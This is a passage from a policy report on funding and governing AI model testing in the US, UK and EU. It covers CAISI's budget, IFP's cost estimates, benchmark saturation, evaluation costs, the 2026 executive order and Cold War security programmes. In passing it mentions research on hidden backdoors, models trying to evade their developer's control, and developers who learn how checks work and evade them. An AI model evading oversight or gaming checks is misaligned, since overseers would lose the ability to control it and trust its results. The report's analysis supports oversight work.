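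Evaluators negotiate these terms with a developer that also chooses who evaluates it. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, according to anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic disputed that this described all its talks, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over whole reports. A contract that Reuters saw could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Refusing payment therefore removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but the developer may still restrict what it publishes.

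According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no stake in it and not to depend on it financially. Accenture could meet the condition on financial dependence, because it is large enough that Anthropic's fees may make little difference to its revenue. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could fail that test because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

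OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators. It said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce the details later. Until it does, it is unclear how many full-time evaluators the pledge will support or who will pay them.

Three state measures could make this demand less dependent on goodwill. Illinois' SB 315 concerns compulsory outside audits of large developers. Unless such a law includes a levy or public money, developers hire and pay their own auditors. California's AB 1405, in its 2025 text, regulated the supply of audits by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and pay a fee before doing audits required by state law, but it would not have funded the audits. California's SB 813, also in its 2025 text, offered developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved private body certified their models. Developers that wanted the protection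 would presumably pay for certification, and could decline it if they found the tests too demanding.

An audit requirement would give evaluators a steady income without annual appropriations, which could justify hiring permanent staff. But it could also lead to cheap audits that satisfy the law and reveal little, as happened under Gujarat's old system.

### Spending inside AI companies

Developers' spending on testing their own models may exceed every grant in the table, but they don't publish comparable totals. To produce one, a company would first have to decide which hours count as safety evaluation, because an engineer might spend the same week building a test to improve a product, checking a safeguard and satisfying an outside evaluator.

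Large pledges don't fill the gap. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. They could meet those targets through alignment research or security work without funding any additional tests. Nvidia has promised computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than half of UK AISI's planned budget. But Nvidia sets the price of the computing power, and a laboratory can't use it to pay salaries.

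## Estimates of what an adequate testing body would cost

In 2026 IFP estimated how much money AI testing needs in the United States by listing the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI and pricing the staff for each. It concluded that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year, more than five times the roughly $15 million it had that year.

### How IFP reaches $84 million

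IFP sorted CAISI's jobs into four workstreams. It estimated the staff needed for each after talking to members of leading evaluation organisations and looking at staffing in similar bodies, including UK AISI. It priced a year of one person's work at about $350,000. To get that figure, it took a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's other internal costs. Dividing each workstream's cost by $350,000 gives its implied headcount.

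| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total (staff rounded separately) | $52.0m | 149 |

IFP then added leaders, operations staff and other support. It put 10% on top of the whole staff bill for overhead, and budgeted a further 10% of the result for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Working backwards from the total gives the staff bill:

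$84m ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) = $64.7m

That pays for about 185 people, 36 more than the workstreams need. Overhead comes to $6.5 million, contracts and grants to $7.1 million, and computing to $5.7 million.

IFP assumes six to ten technical employees for each support employee, but its estimate includes 149 technical employees and 36 support employees, or about four to one. With the assumed ratios, the total would be $74 million to $79 million. IFP may have applied the ratio separately to leadership, operations and briefing staff.

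Every part of the total rises and falls with staff pay, even computing, because IFP sets it as a share of staff costs. If the tokens for a typical test cost ten times as much, this method would still produce an estimate of $5.7 million.

The total also covers work other than testing. The two workstreams that build and run evaluations account for $38.3 million, about three quarters of the $52 million, and some of that pays for standards. But IFP assigned few people to tests of general ability, because companies already do those well. It also thinks that research on hidden backdoors and on resistance to attack could use many more staff than it allowed for. The $84 million is therefore the cost of one administration's list of tasks, and would change if the list gave more weight to how models behave unprompted.

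### Competing targets

IFP also estimated the cost of a smaller CAISI. Others have proposed their own figures, and one of the most ambitious is in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

| Origin of the figure | Annual sum | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| House bill to authorise CAISI | $20m | A ceiling under House rules |
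| IFP's limited version | $26m | Staff for core tasks only |
| Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | $27m | CAISI's existing $11m plus a list of new posts and contracts |
| FAS | $67m to $155m, plus $155m to $275m to set up | 80 to 150 technical staff and a secure computing facility |
| IFP's full version | $84m | Staff for every readiness task in the AI Action Plan |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte | about $100m | Judgement about CAISI's workload |
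| IFP's match with Britain | $850m | Britain's share of public spending |

The $20 million is a poor measure of need. According to Transformer, a procedural rule stops House bills from giving agencies more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the bill's drafters set the amount at that ceiling.

IFP's limited version would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. If it has the same proportions as the full version, it would employ about 57 people and spend $1.8 million on computing. NIST reached the administration's figure of $27 million by adding posts to its existing centre, while IFP started from the tasks. The two estimates are close, but IFP already knew the administration's figure when it published its own, so their closeness is weak evidence that either is right.

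Obernolte, a California Republican, first proposed $100 million in a draft of the Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would authorise that sum for each of fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Later in June he offered an amendment to put the same annual sum into the narrower House bill, arguing that CAISI would have too many responsibilities for $20 million, but he then withdrew it. Roll Call quotes him as saying it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". In July he still expected the need to be "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP's costing gives his estimate some support, but he has presented the figure as a judgement he expects to revise.

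FAS asks for more mainly because it wants a computing facility that could withstand an attack by a foreign government. Some tests need a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone who stores them becomes a target for theft. Spread over five years, the set-up cost adds $31 million to $55 million a year, bringing the annual total to $98 million to $210 million. The chips are a small part of this, since FAS cites an estimate that 128 to 512 of the best ones would be enough. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses a rental rate of $2.50 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. At that rate, renting 512 chips for a year would cost about $11 million, and IFP's $5.7 million would rent about 260. IFP doesn't include a secure building in its costs, so a CAISI with that budget would have to borrow one, perhaps from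 the Energy Department.

The $850 million is what the United States would spend if its testing centre took the same share of the government's budget as Britain's does. That measures a government's effort relative to its budget, but the work needed doesn't grow with the size of the government. Both countries test the same frontier models, and a cyber range costs about as much to build in one as in the other. The figure also looks too high for an equal share. UK AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, so $850 million implies that the US government spends nearly ten times as much as Britain's. Federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and British public spending about £1.3 trillion ($1.7 trillion), so the ratio is about four and an equal share would be roughly $360 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

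### How long a test stays useful

IFP expects that tests "can run for many years before needing major updates", which would let CAISI hire engineers early and move them to other work later. Recent experience with capability tests suggests that tests become outdated much sooner.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that by September 2026, 14 months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had declared it saturated.

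METR's tasks became too easy for new models faster. METR (2026) released a larger suite in January but acknowledged that it, too, had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite "nearly saturated". In November METR added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities it tracks as getting harder to measure, even with the new tasks.

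Tests also need repairs before they become too easy for models. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems and published a corrected version. The Decoder reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct answers. In a test for dangerous abilities, the same fault would make a model look safer than it is. Errors can also raise scores. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of TAU-bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents.

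IFP's assumption is more plausible for some of CAISI's work. A test that every frontier model passes can still show when a cheaper or foreign model reaches the same level, and CAISI does test foreign models. Checks for political censorship or hidden backdoors don't become obsolete just because models become more capable, although a developer who learns how a check works may be able to evade it.

The cost depends heavily on how long the tests stay useful. The table assumes that a complete set takes either one or three years of IFP's $24.6 million workstream to build, and divides that cost by the number of years the set lasts. Both assumptions count all of the workstream's spending as the cost of tests, although it also produces standards.

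| Cost of building the set | Lasts five years | Lasts two years | Lasts 14 months | Lasts one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $24.6m | $4.9m a year | $12.3m | $21.1m | $24.6m |
| $73.8m | $14.8m a year | $36.9m | $63.3m | $73.8m |

IFP's budget would cover replacing the cheaper set every year, since the budget already includes $24.6 million annually for the workstream. That would keep all 70 builders rebuilding, while a set that lasted five years would let 56 of them move to other work after the first year. Replacing the more expensive set every year would cost $49.2 million a year more than the workstream provides. After IFP's additions for overhead, contracts and computing, the total would rise from $84 million to about $148 million. Builders can usually reuse some software and tasks, which would reduce these sums.

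AI models might eventually make tests cheaper to build by doing part of the work. METR asked models to design new evaluations as one of its November tasks, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

### What single evaluations cost

Researchers have measured computing costs most carefully for benchmarks of general ability. These figures are also useful for safety evaluation, because a model looking for software flaws uses tokens much as one fixing them does. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) put the cost of a later, slightly larger set of results at about $46,000. Figures from Hugging Face show that costs vary widely between benchmarks.

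| What one run covers | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| 102 data-analysis tasks (ScienceAgentBench) | $0.19 to $77 |
| Questions that need web searches and reasoning (GAIA) | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| 75 machine-learning competitions (MLE-bench) | about $5,500 |
| Replicating 20 research papers (PaperBench) | about $9,500 |

One run isn't enough to trust a score. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and running the nine-benchmark exercise eight times would cost about $320,000. IFP's annual computing budget would pay for that nearly 18 times. Building a test also uses computing. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that developing an agent can take dozens of benchmark runs, and that each run costs several hundred dollars on SWE-bench Verified and more than $2,200 for the costliest model on a version with images.

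Evaluators can save money by running fewer tasks. According to Hugging Face, benchmarks of short questions can shrink by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but benchmarks for agents can shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. One method for agents keeps only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. This method is better suited to ranking models than to evaluating safety, because it discards the hardest tasks, where a new danger would first appear.

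Staff and volunteers cost far more than tokens. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week before their shared software existed, or about $6,700 at IFP's rate. That rate, roughly $175 an hour, also gives a rough price for human baselines. For METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems, experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. Their time would be worth up to $99,400, or $1,400 an attempt. A model's attempt at one problem costs between $20 and $120 in computing. Redwood Research finds a similar gap. On tasks that frontier models complete about half the time, the models cost roughly 3% of what a person would.

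The gap matters more as tasks get longer. METR's baseliners have about five years' relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Suppose an evaluator wanted three usable baselines for each of 100 tasks that take a working week. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, about five attempts in eight were usable, so the evaluator would need about 480 attempts. If each took 40 hours, they would cost about $3.4 million, well over half of IFP's annual computing budget. Estimating the times instead of measuring them would be much cheaper but less reliable.

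Laboratory trials need even more people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Some could use AI models and the others only the internet. Nine people finished the whole sequence, four with AI and five without. With so few finishing, the trial could have missed a real effect in either direction. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 6% to 12% would take about 350 people in each group, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If each worked for 100 hours at $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $1.8 million, before materials, laboratory space and supervisors. The trial used models from mid-2025, so an evaluator would have to pay for a new trial to test current models.

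Some evaluations consist mostly of expert judgement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Six people working full-time for 11 weeks would cost about $440,000 at IFP's rate. At that price, the budget for IFP's full version could pay for a team of six for each of several developers.

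### When more money would not buy more tests

The case against a much larger budget is that CAISI might not be able to spend it well. IFP's 185 people would be nearly three times the equivalent of 67 full-time staff that NIST devoted to all its AI work in fiscal 2025. By IFP's formula, CAISI's $15 million pays for about 33 people. If its staff grew by half every year, CAISI would need more than four years to reach 185.

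Pay is the most obvious obstacle to hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House in July that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) also cites slow hiring and divestment rules, which can make recruits give up shares in companies that their work affects. Someone leaving an AI developer may own shares worth many years of a federal salary. A larger appropriation would not change these rules. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, and Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the cap because he did not yet know the right number.

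Kratsios nevertheless concluded that CAISI needs more resources to attract talented people for limited periods of service. More money helps most where federal pay and hiring rules are flexible. NIST can pay some senior researchers above the normal cap, and IFP's budget includes $7.1 million for outside contracts and grants, which need far fewer federal employees. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. An outside organisation would run it, so its staff would not be civil servants. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff inside an ordinary government department, which shows that a public body can hire at this scale.

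Security clearances limit how much work CAISI could give to contractors. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who wants mandatory government reviews, says outside testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A contractor without clearances could still build a cyber range or recruit human baseliners, but couldn't test a model against classified information about nuclear weapons.

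However large its budget, a testing body cannot get access that a developer refuses to give. Even METR's investigation inside Anthropic ended with redactions, which METR said included some of the findings that most shaped its conclusions about risk (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced a bill on 10 November 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release. The government would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible extension of another 30. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The government would no longer need to negotiate for access, but it could fully review a model only if it had enough cleared staff and working tests when the model arrived.

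## Who sets priorities for AI testing

The bill Gottheimer and Lawler introduced in November would send new models to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency. But CAISI has been testing such models since the Biden administration. Only Congress and the president can decide which agency does what, and the White House changed the arrangement several times during 2026.

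### What CAISI has on paper

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan gave CAISI the long list of jobs behind IFP's $84 million estimate, from bringing AI expertise into government to shaping international standards. According to Transformer, CAISI's current duties include managing the voluntary agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Only the coordinating role comes close to setting priorities for anyone else, and it gives CAISI no control over other agencies' money. No statute sets out these duties, so the administration can reassign them without Congress's approval. The House bill to authorise CAISI would write its existing role into law.

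### What Executive Order 14409 changed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, largely in response to Mythos Preview. The text, The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, puts three agencies in the lead:

- The Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and shares responsibility for a new model-testing scheme.
- The NSA shares responsibility for the scheme, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", the ones the government wants to see early.
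- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, is the third lead on the scheme and also issues directives to protect civilian federal networks.

The agencies had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for government access to models. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that the White House dropped an earlier plan for 90 days.

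The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, a much smaller part. The three lead agencies must consult Commerce, through NIST, when they design the scheme. But the officials whom the NSA director consults about which models to cover include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA's director, and no one from Commerce.

The scheme is also narrower than CAISI's work because it measures only cyber abilities. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a pathogen or tried to evade its developer's control. According to Federal News Network, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the framework was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not for incremental new versions. But small updates can matter a lot, as Mythos Preview's newer checkpoint showed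 on UK AISI's second cyber range.

The developer first decides whether to submit a model for testing, because the government can't measure a model it hasn't received and the order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance. That choice may be less voluntary than it sounds. In a law firm's analysis, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn that developers that stay out could be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or early access to federal cybersecurity resources.

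The order provides no money. Agencies must carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations", which in practice means using their existing budgets. The one funding measure is a request for the White House budget office to look for existing grant programmes that could support AI tools for finding software flaws.

Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that a separate national security directive gave agencies until October to develop standard methods for testing AI systems used in national security. The directive also required them to set up a programme in which security agencies and AI developers would jointly try to break models. These tests could easily overlap with the NSA's and CAISI's.

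### Who has what

The table covers the main American bodies. A dash means that no separate sum for testing is public.

| Body | Mandate | Money for testing | Relevant expertise | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tasks in the AI Action Plan, with no statute behind them | About $10m a year | Evaluating frontier models | Voluntary agreements |
| Treasury | Joint lead under the order | — | Protecting the financial system | Voluntary framework |
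| NSA | Joint lead, and decides which models are covered | — | Cyberattack and defence, including secret methods | Voluntary framework |
| CISA | Joint lead under the order | — | Defending civilian networks | Voluntary framework |
| White House science and cyber offices | Advice under the order, and reported oversight of CAISI | — | Coordinating policy | Through the agencies |
| Developers | Their own policies and voluntary pledges | — | Detailed knowledge of their own models | Full access to their own models |

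CAISI has the clearest expertise in testing frontier models but no authority to act on its results, and an episode in June showed how little influence those results could have. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over concerns that they could carry out cyberattacks, then lifted the controls about two weeks later. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline, according to Transformer, but the decisions resulted from a struggle between senior officials, advisers and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to help reopen access.

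Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong" (quoted in Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*, Daily Signal). If that is true, CAISI's work may have helped Anthropic get the controls lifted. But Anthropic had an interest in describing the results favourably, and by then CAISI had stopped publishing reports that would let outsiders check its account.

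In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. In both cases, officials restricted a model before the new testing framework existed. They had the power to stop a release but no agreed test for deciding when to do so.

### CAISI's leadership and reporting in 2026

Some of what happened to CAISI in 2026 is on the public record, but the explanations come mostly from unnamed officials and sometimes conflict.

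In April, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. Commerce confirmed Fall's selection on the record. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a report in The Hill that this happened four days after he started. Sources told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that Burns was still completing the hiring process. Both could be true if he started work before the process was finished.

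In May, Commerce removed from its website an announcement of CAISI's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no reason. One unnamed person told Axios that CAISI had to take the page down while the White House worked on its order. Removing the announcement didn't necessarily end the agreements, and two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing models.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* repeats that account and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. No public directive confirms the instruction, but CAISI had not resumed publishing by November.

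Fall resigned in July after about three months. Commerce confirmed this to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) and said NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director. Raman had taken over NIST only three weeks earlier. An unnamed Commerce official said the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary, and Commerce expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent head.

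On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. Eight days later, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to Reuters' summary of that report, a senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, the White House was already involved in running CAISI before the executive order.

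Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Their account is consistent with the planned move but doesn't prove that the three officials formally changed jobs. CAISI is still officially part of the Commerce Department.

### The case for moving closer to the president

A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with Commerce showed why CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions. The June restrictions partly support this view, since CAISI tested the technology but others decided what to do. People who brief the president's staff directly may be better able to influence a decision before it is made.

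Some people argue that the move could also raise CAISI's profile and perhaps bring it more money, according to the Associated Press story that ABC News republished. There is little sign of extra money yet. The administration requested a larger CAISI budget in April, months before the reported move, and Congress has still not approved it.

Secrecy also has advantages. A detailed report on how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and developers may share more with a tester that keeps their information private. The NSA can compare a model against secret attack methods that CAISI's researchers might not know about. These are good reasons to classify some findings, but not to withhold every report. UK AISI published its Mythos results, including the number of steps the model completed and the limits of the test, without giving instructions for an attack.

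In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican senator Ted Budd asks them to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd 2026). He argues that public findings help researchers and companies, and points to CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which businesses can use to decide which models to avoid. Budd supports the NSA's involvement and wants it to work with CAISI, so opposition to the publication halt doesn't come only from critics of the administration's approach to AI.

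Budd also understood the order as letting the NSA director decide when the government shares test results with developers and researchers. The order gives the director authority over which models count as covered, but states only that the agencies will share assessments "as appropriate". The public text therefore does not make clear who could lift the halt.

Some critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, the Associated Press reports. Their evidence so far is the new reporting line and the end of public reports. No altered result is known, but outsiders would struggle to discover one because they can no longer compare CAISI's published findings with what developers disclose.

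A formal division of powers could address part of this concern. CAISI could report to the White House on urgent threats while keeping a legal right to publish non-classified results. The president's advisers could reject a finding but would have to explain why.

### Attempts to coordinate

The administration announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created under the order, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials want it to stop government and industry duplicating each other's scans for software flaws. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) names the Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense as the departments responsible. PYMNTS notes that the announcement left out CAISI.

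Gold Eagle deals with software faults, so it doesn't decide which dangerous abilities to test AI models for. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies finished the model-testing framework by the 1 August deadline. The government had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Officials planned to brief some companies privately, but Semafor pointed out that others might have to decide whether to join without seeing the rules. Evaluators outside government can't easily avoid duplicating tests if they don't know what the framework covers.

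Clayton's Super Intelligence Force could eventually set priorities across agencies. It includes the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, and the Defense Department's research chief. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists nobody from the Commerce Department. The group reports to Trump and Wiles, but the announcement didn't specify any powers. Its first task is to report within 120 days on AI risks and the government's role, according to Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. If the 120 days began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

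The Justice Department created a similarly named task force in November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters. Investigating people who misuse AI is different from testing models, so the task force probably creates more confusion over names than duplication of work.

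Developers may settle some standards before Clayton's group reports. Under the White House accord of September, they will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report drawing on Reuters, says developers have until 31 December to hire an outside auditor and until 31 January to set minimum standards for internal controls. If both timetables hold, the internal-control standards will be in place a day before Clayton's group reports.

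OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends that shared standards start with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. It also proposes that progress beyond the first threshold depend mainly on whether people can monitor the model. Common measurements would help developers compare their progress, and OpenAI says it currently makes safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards. But perplexity measures general ability, so it can't show whether a model will help an attacker or resist human control.

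### How Britain and the European Union divide the work

Britain gives one institute, UK AISI, a clearer role. It tests models, advises other parts of government and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. Like CAISI, UK AISI has no direct power to regulate developers. Its influence comes from useful results and regular contact with people who can act on them.

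UK AISI can also fund some of its priorities. The institute says it published a research agenda in May 2025 and had earlier offered bounties for new tests of dangerous abilities. It can build a test itself, pay an outside researcher to build one or ask another institute to share one. With these options, it comes close to being a priority-setting body for publicly funded testing in Britain, although it can't direct the spending of developers or private donors.

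The British example shows that an institute can have close ties to a head of government and still publish research, but CAISI might not do the same inside the White House. Leung's two roles could create pressure to avoid embarrassing the government. UK AISI also has a much larger budget, so giving CAISI the same place in government wouldn't give it the same capacity.

On paper, the European Union's AI Office has an even stronger combination of powers. It can demand access to general-purpose models, and its 2025 tender funded tests for five risks. The Commission therefore had to decide which risks to test for and how much to spend on each.

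### What international and industry bodies can decide

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science helps governments agree on testing methods. A joint exercise in July 2025 looked at how to test AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Such exercises can show when two institutes' results differ because they set up the same test differently. But the network appears to have no money to distribute, and it can't order a member to test a neglected danger.

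Two governments can go further if they agree to share models, as Britain and the United States did in April 2024. By the end of that year, their institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The two institutes could divide the work and check each other's results without first persuading the other members of a network. The arrangement still depended on developers agreeing to give both institutes access.

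Standards bodies mostly work on what happens after an evaluator has decided what to test. NIST's draft guidance, for instance, covers how to run benchmarks and report results. International standards organisations also rely on members reaching agreement, and generally don't pay for tests. Their work can make evaluations easier to compare, but it doesn't ensure that anyone evaluates the most serious threat first.

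The Singapore Consensus set out shared research priorities but provided no funding. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund paid for the projects it chose, but only on a small scale. Coefficient Giving can do more to steer non-profit evaluators because it decides which proposals to fund, though it has no authority over government agencies and no right to test a developer's model.

### Which problems came from divided authority

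Overlap between CAISI and the new federal scheme is the clearest example. Unnamed officials told the Wall Street Journal that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing, and Semafor expected the framework to resemble existing evaluations. CAISI also already had agreements that allowed classified testing. A second group could still be useful if the NSA brought different methods, but there is much less benefit in paying two teams to make the same mistakes. (The United States divided computer security between the NSA and NIST's predecessor in the 1980s, with consequences that the next section examines.)

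Divided authority probably also contributed to CAISI's leadership problems. Commerce chose a director, and the White House apparently removed him. Commerce and the president's advisers then reportedly shared management of CAISI while it went months without a permanent head. Candidates for the job would have had good reason to wonder whose instructions to follow and who could dismiss them. But if Commerce really did intend Fall's appointment to be temporary, he may have left simply for that reason.

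Another reason the order focused narrowly on cyber threats is that the White House chose to respond to Mythos, which had just shown what a model could do in that area. A single agency could have made the same choice. Keeping CAISI separate may even have prevented some work on biological threats and loss of control from becoming part of a cyber programme.

The publication halt is stronger evidence against putting one office in charge of everything. Officials near the president apparently had enough authority to stop a whole series of reports. The White House didn't control UK AISI, so readers could still learn about some weaknesses from its findings in developers' reports. A single international testing body might have avoided some duplicate work, but one bad decision could then have stopped both the report series and the findings that UK AISI supplied.

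CAISI's budget was flat before the order, so the new division of roles didn't cause that. But the other agencies' involvement may make a small budget easier to defend, since legislators can point to testing elsewhere. Congress could give CAISI more money without settling every dispute over its role.

Some gaps, such as the lack of outside assessments of developers' safety culture, may exist because nobody has agreed to pay for the work. A coordinator could identify these gaps and ask an agency to fill them. Someone would still have to fund the tests, recruit people to run them and persuade the developer to give those people access.

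## Case histories of security programmes built before a crisis

The American government funded four security programmes before anyone had suffered the disasters they guarded against. They look like exceptions to focusing-event theory, which predicts that governments will pay for defences only after a shock. Project VELA paid for research on detecting underground nuclear tests. Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. The Orange Book programme tested the security of commercial computers, and a public competition run by NIST produced encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The questions for each programme are who gave the warning, who controlled the budget, what forced a decision, how long it took to get a usable tool, whether the tool worked, and whether a shock had in fact come first.

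### Project VELA

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and each side needed to know whether it could catch the other cheating. Explosions in the air or the sea are easy to detect from sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. Only seismic waves reveal a contained explosion deep underground, and earthquakes produce those too. Experts met in Geneva that summer with data from a single contained underground test, an American explosion called RAINIER, equivalent to 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons) of TNT. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the experts still agreed to recommend a network of 160 to 170 land stations. The network's British designer thought it could identify 90% of events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more.

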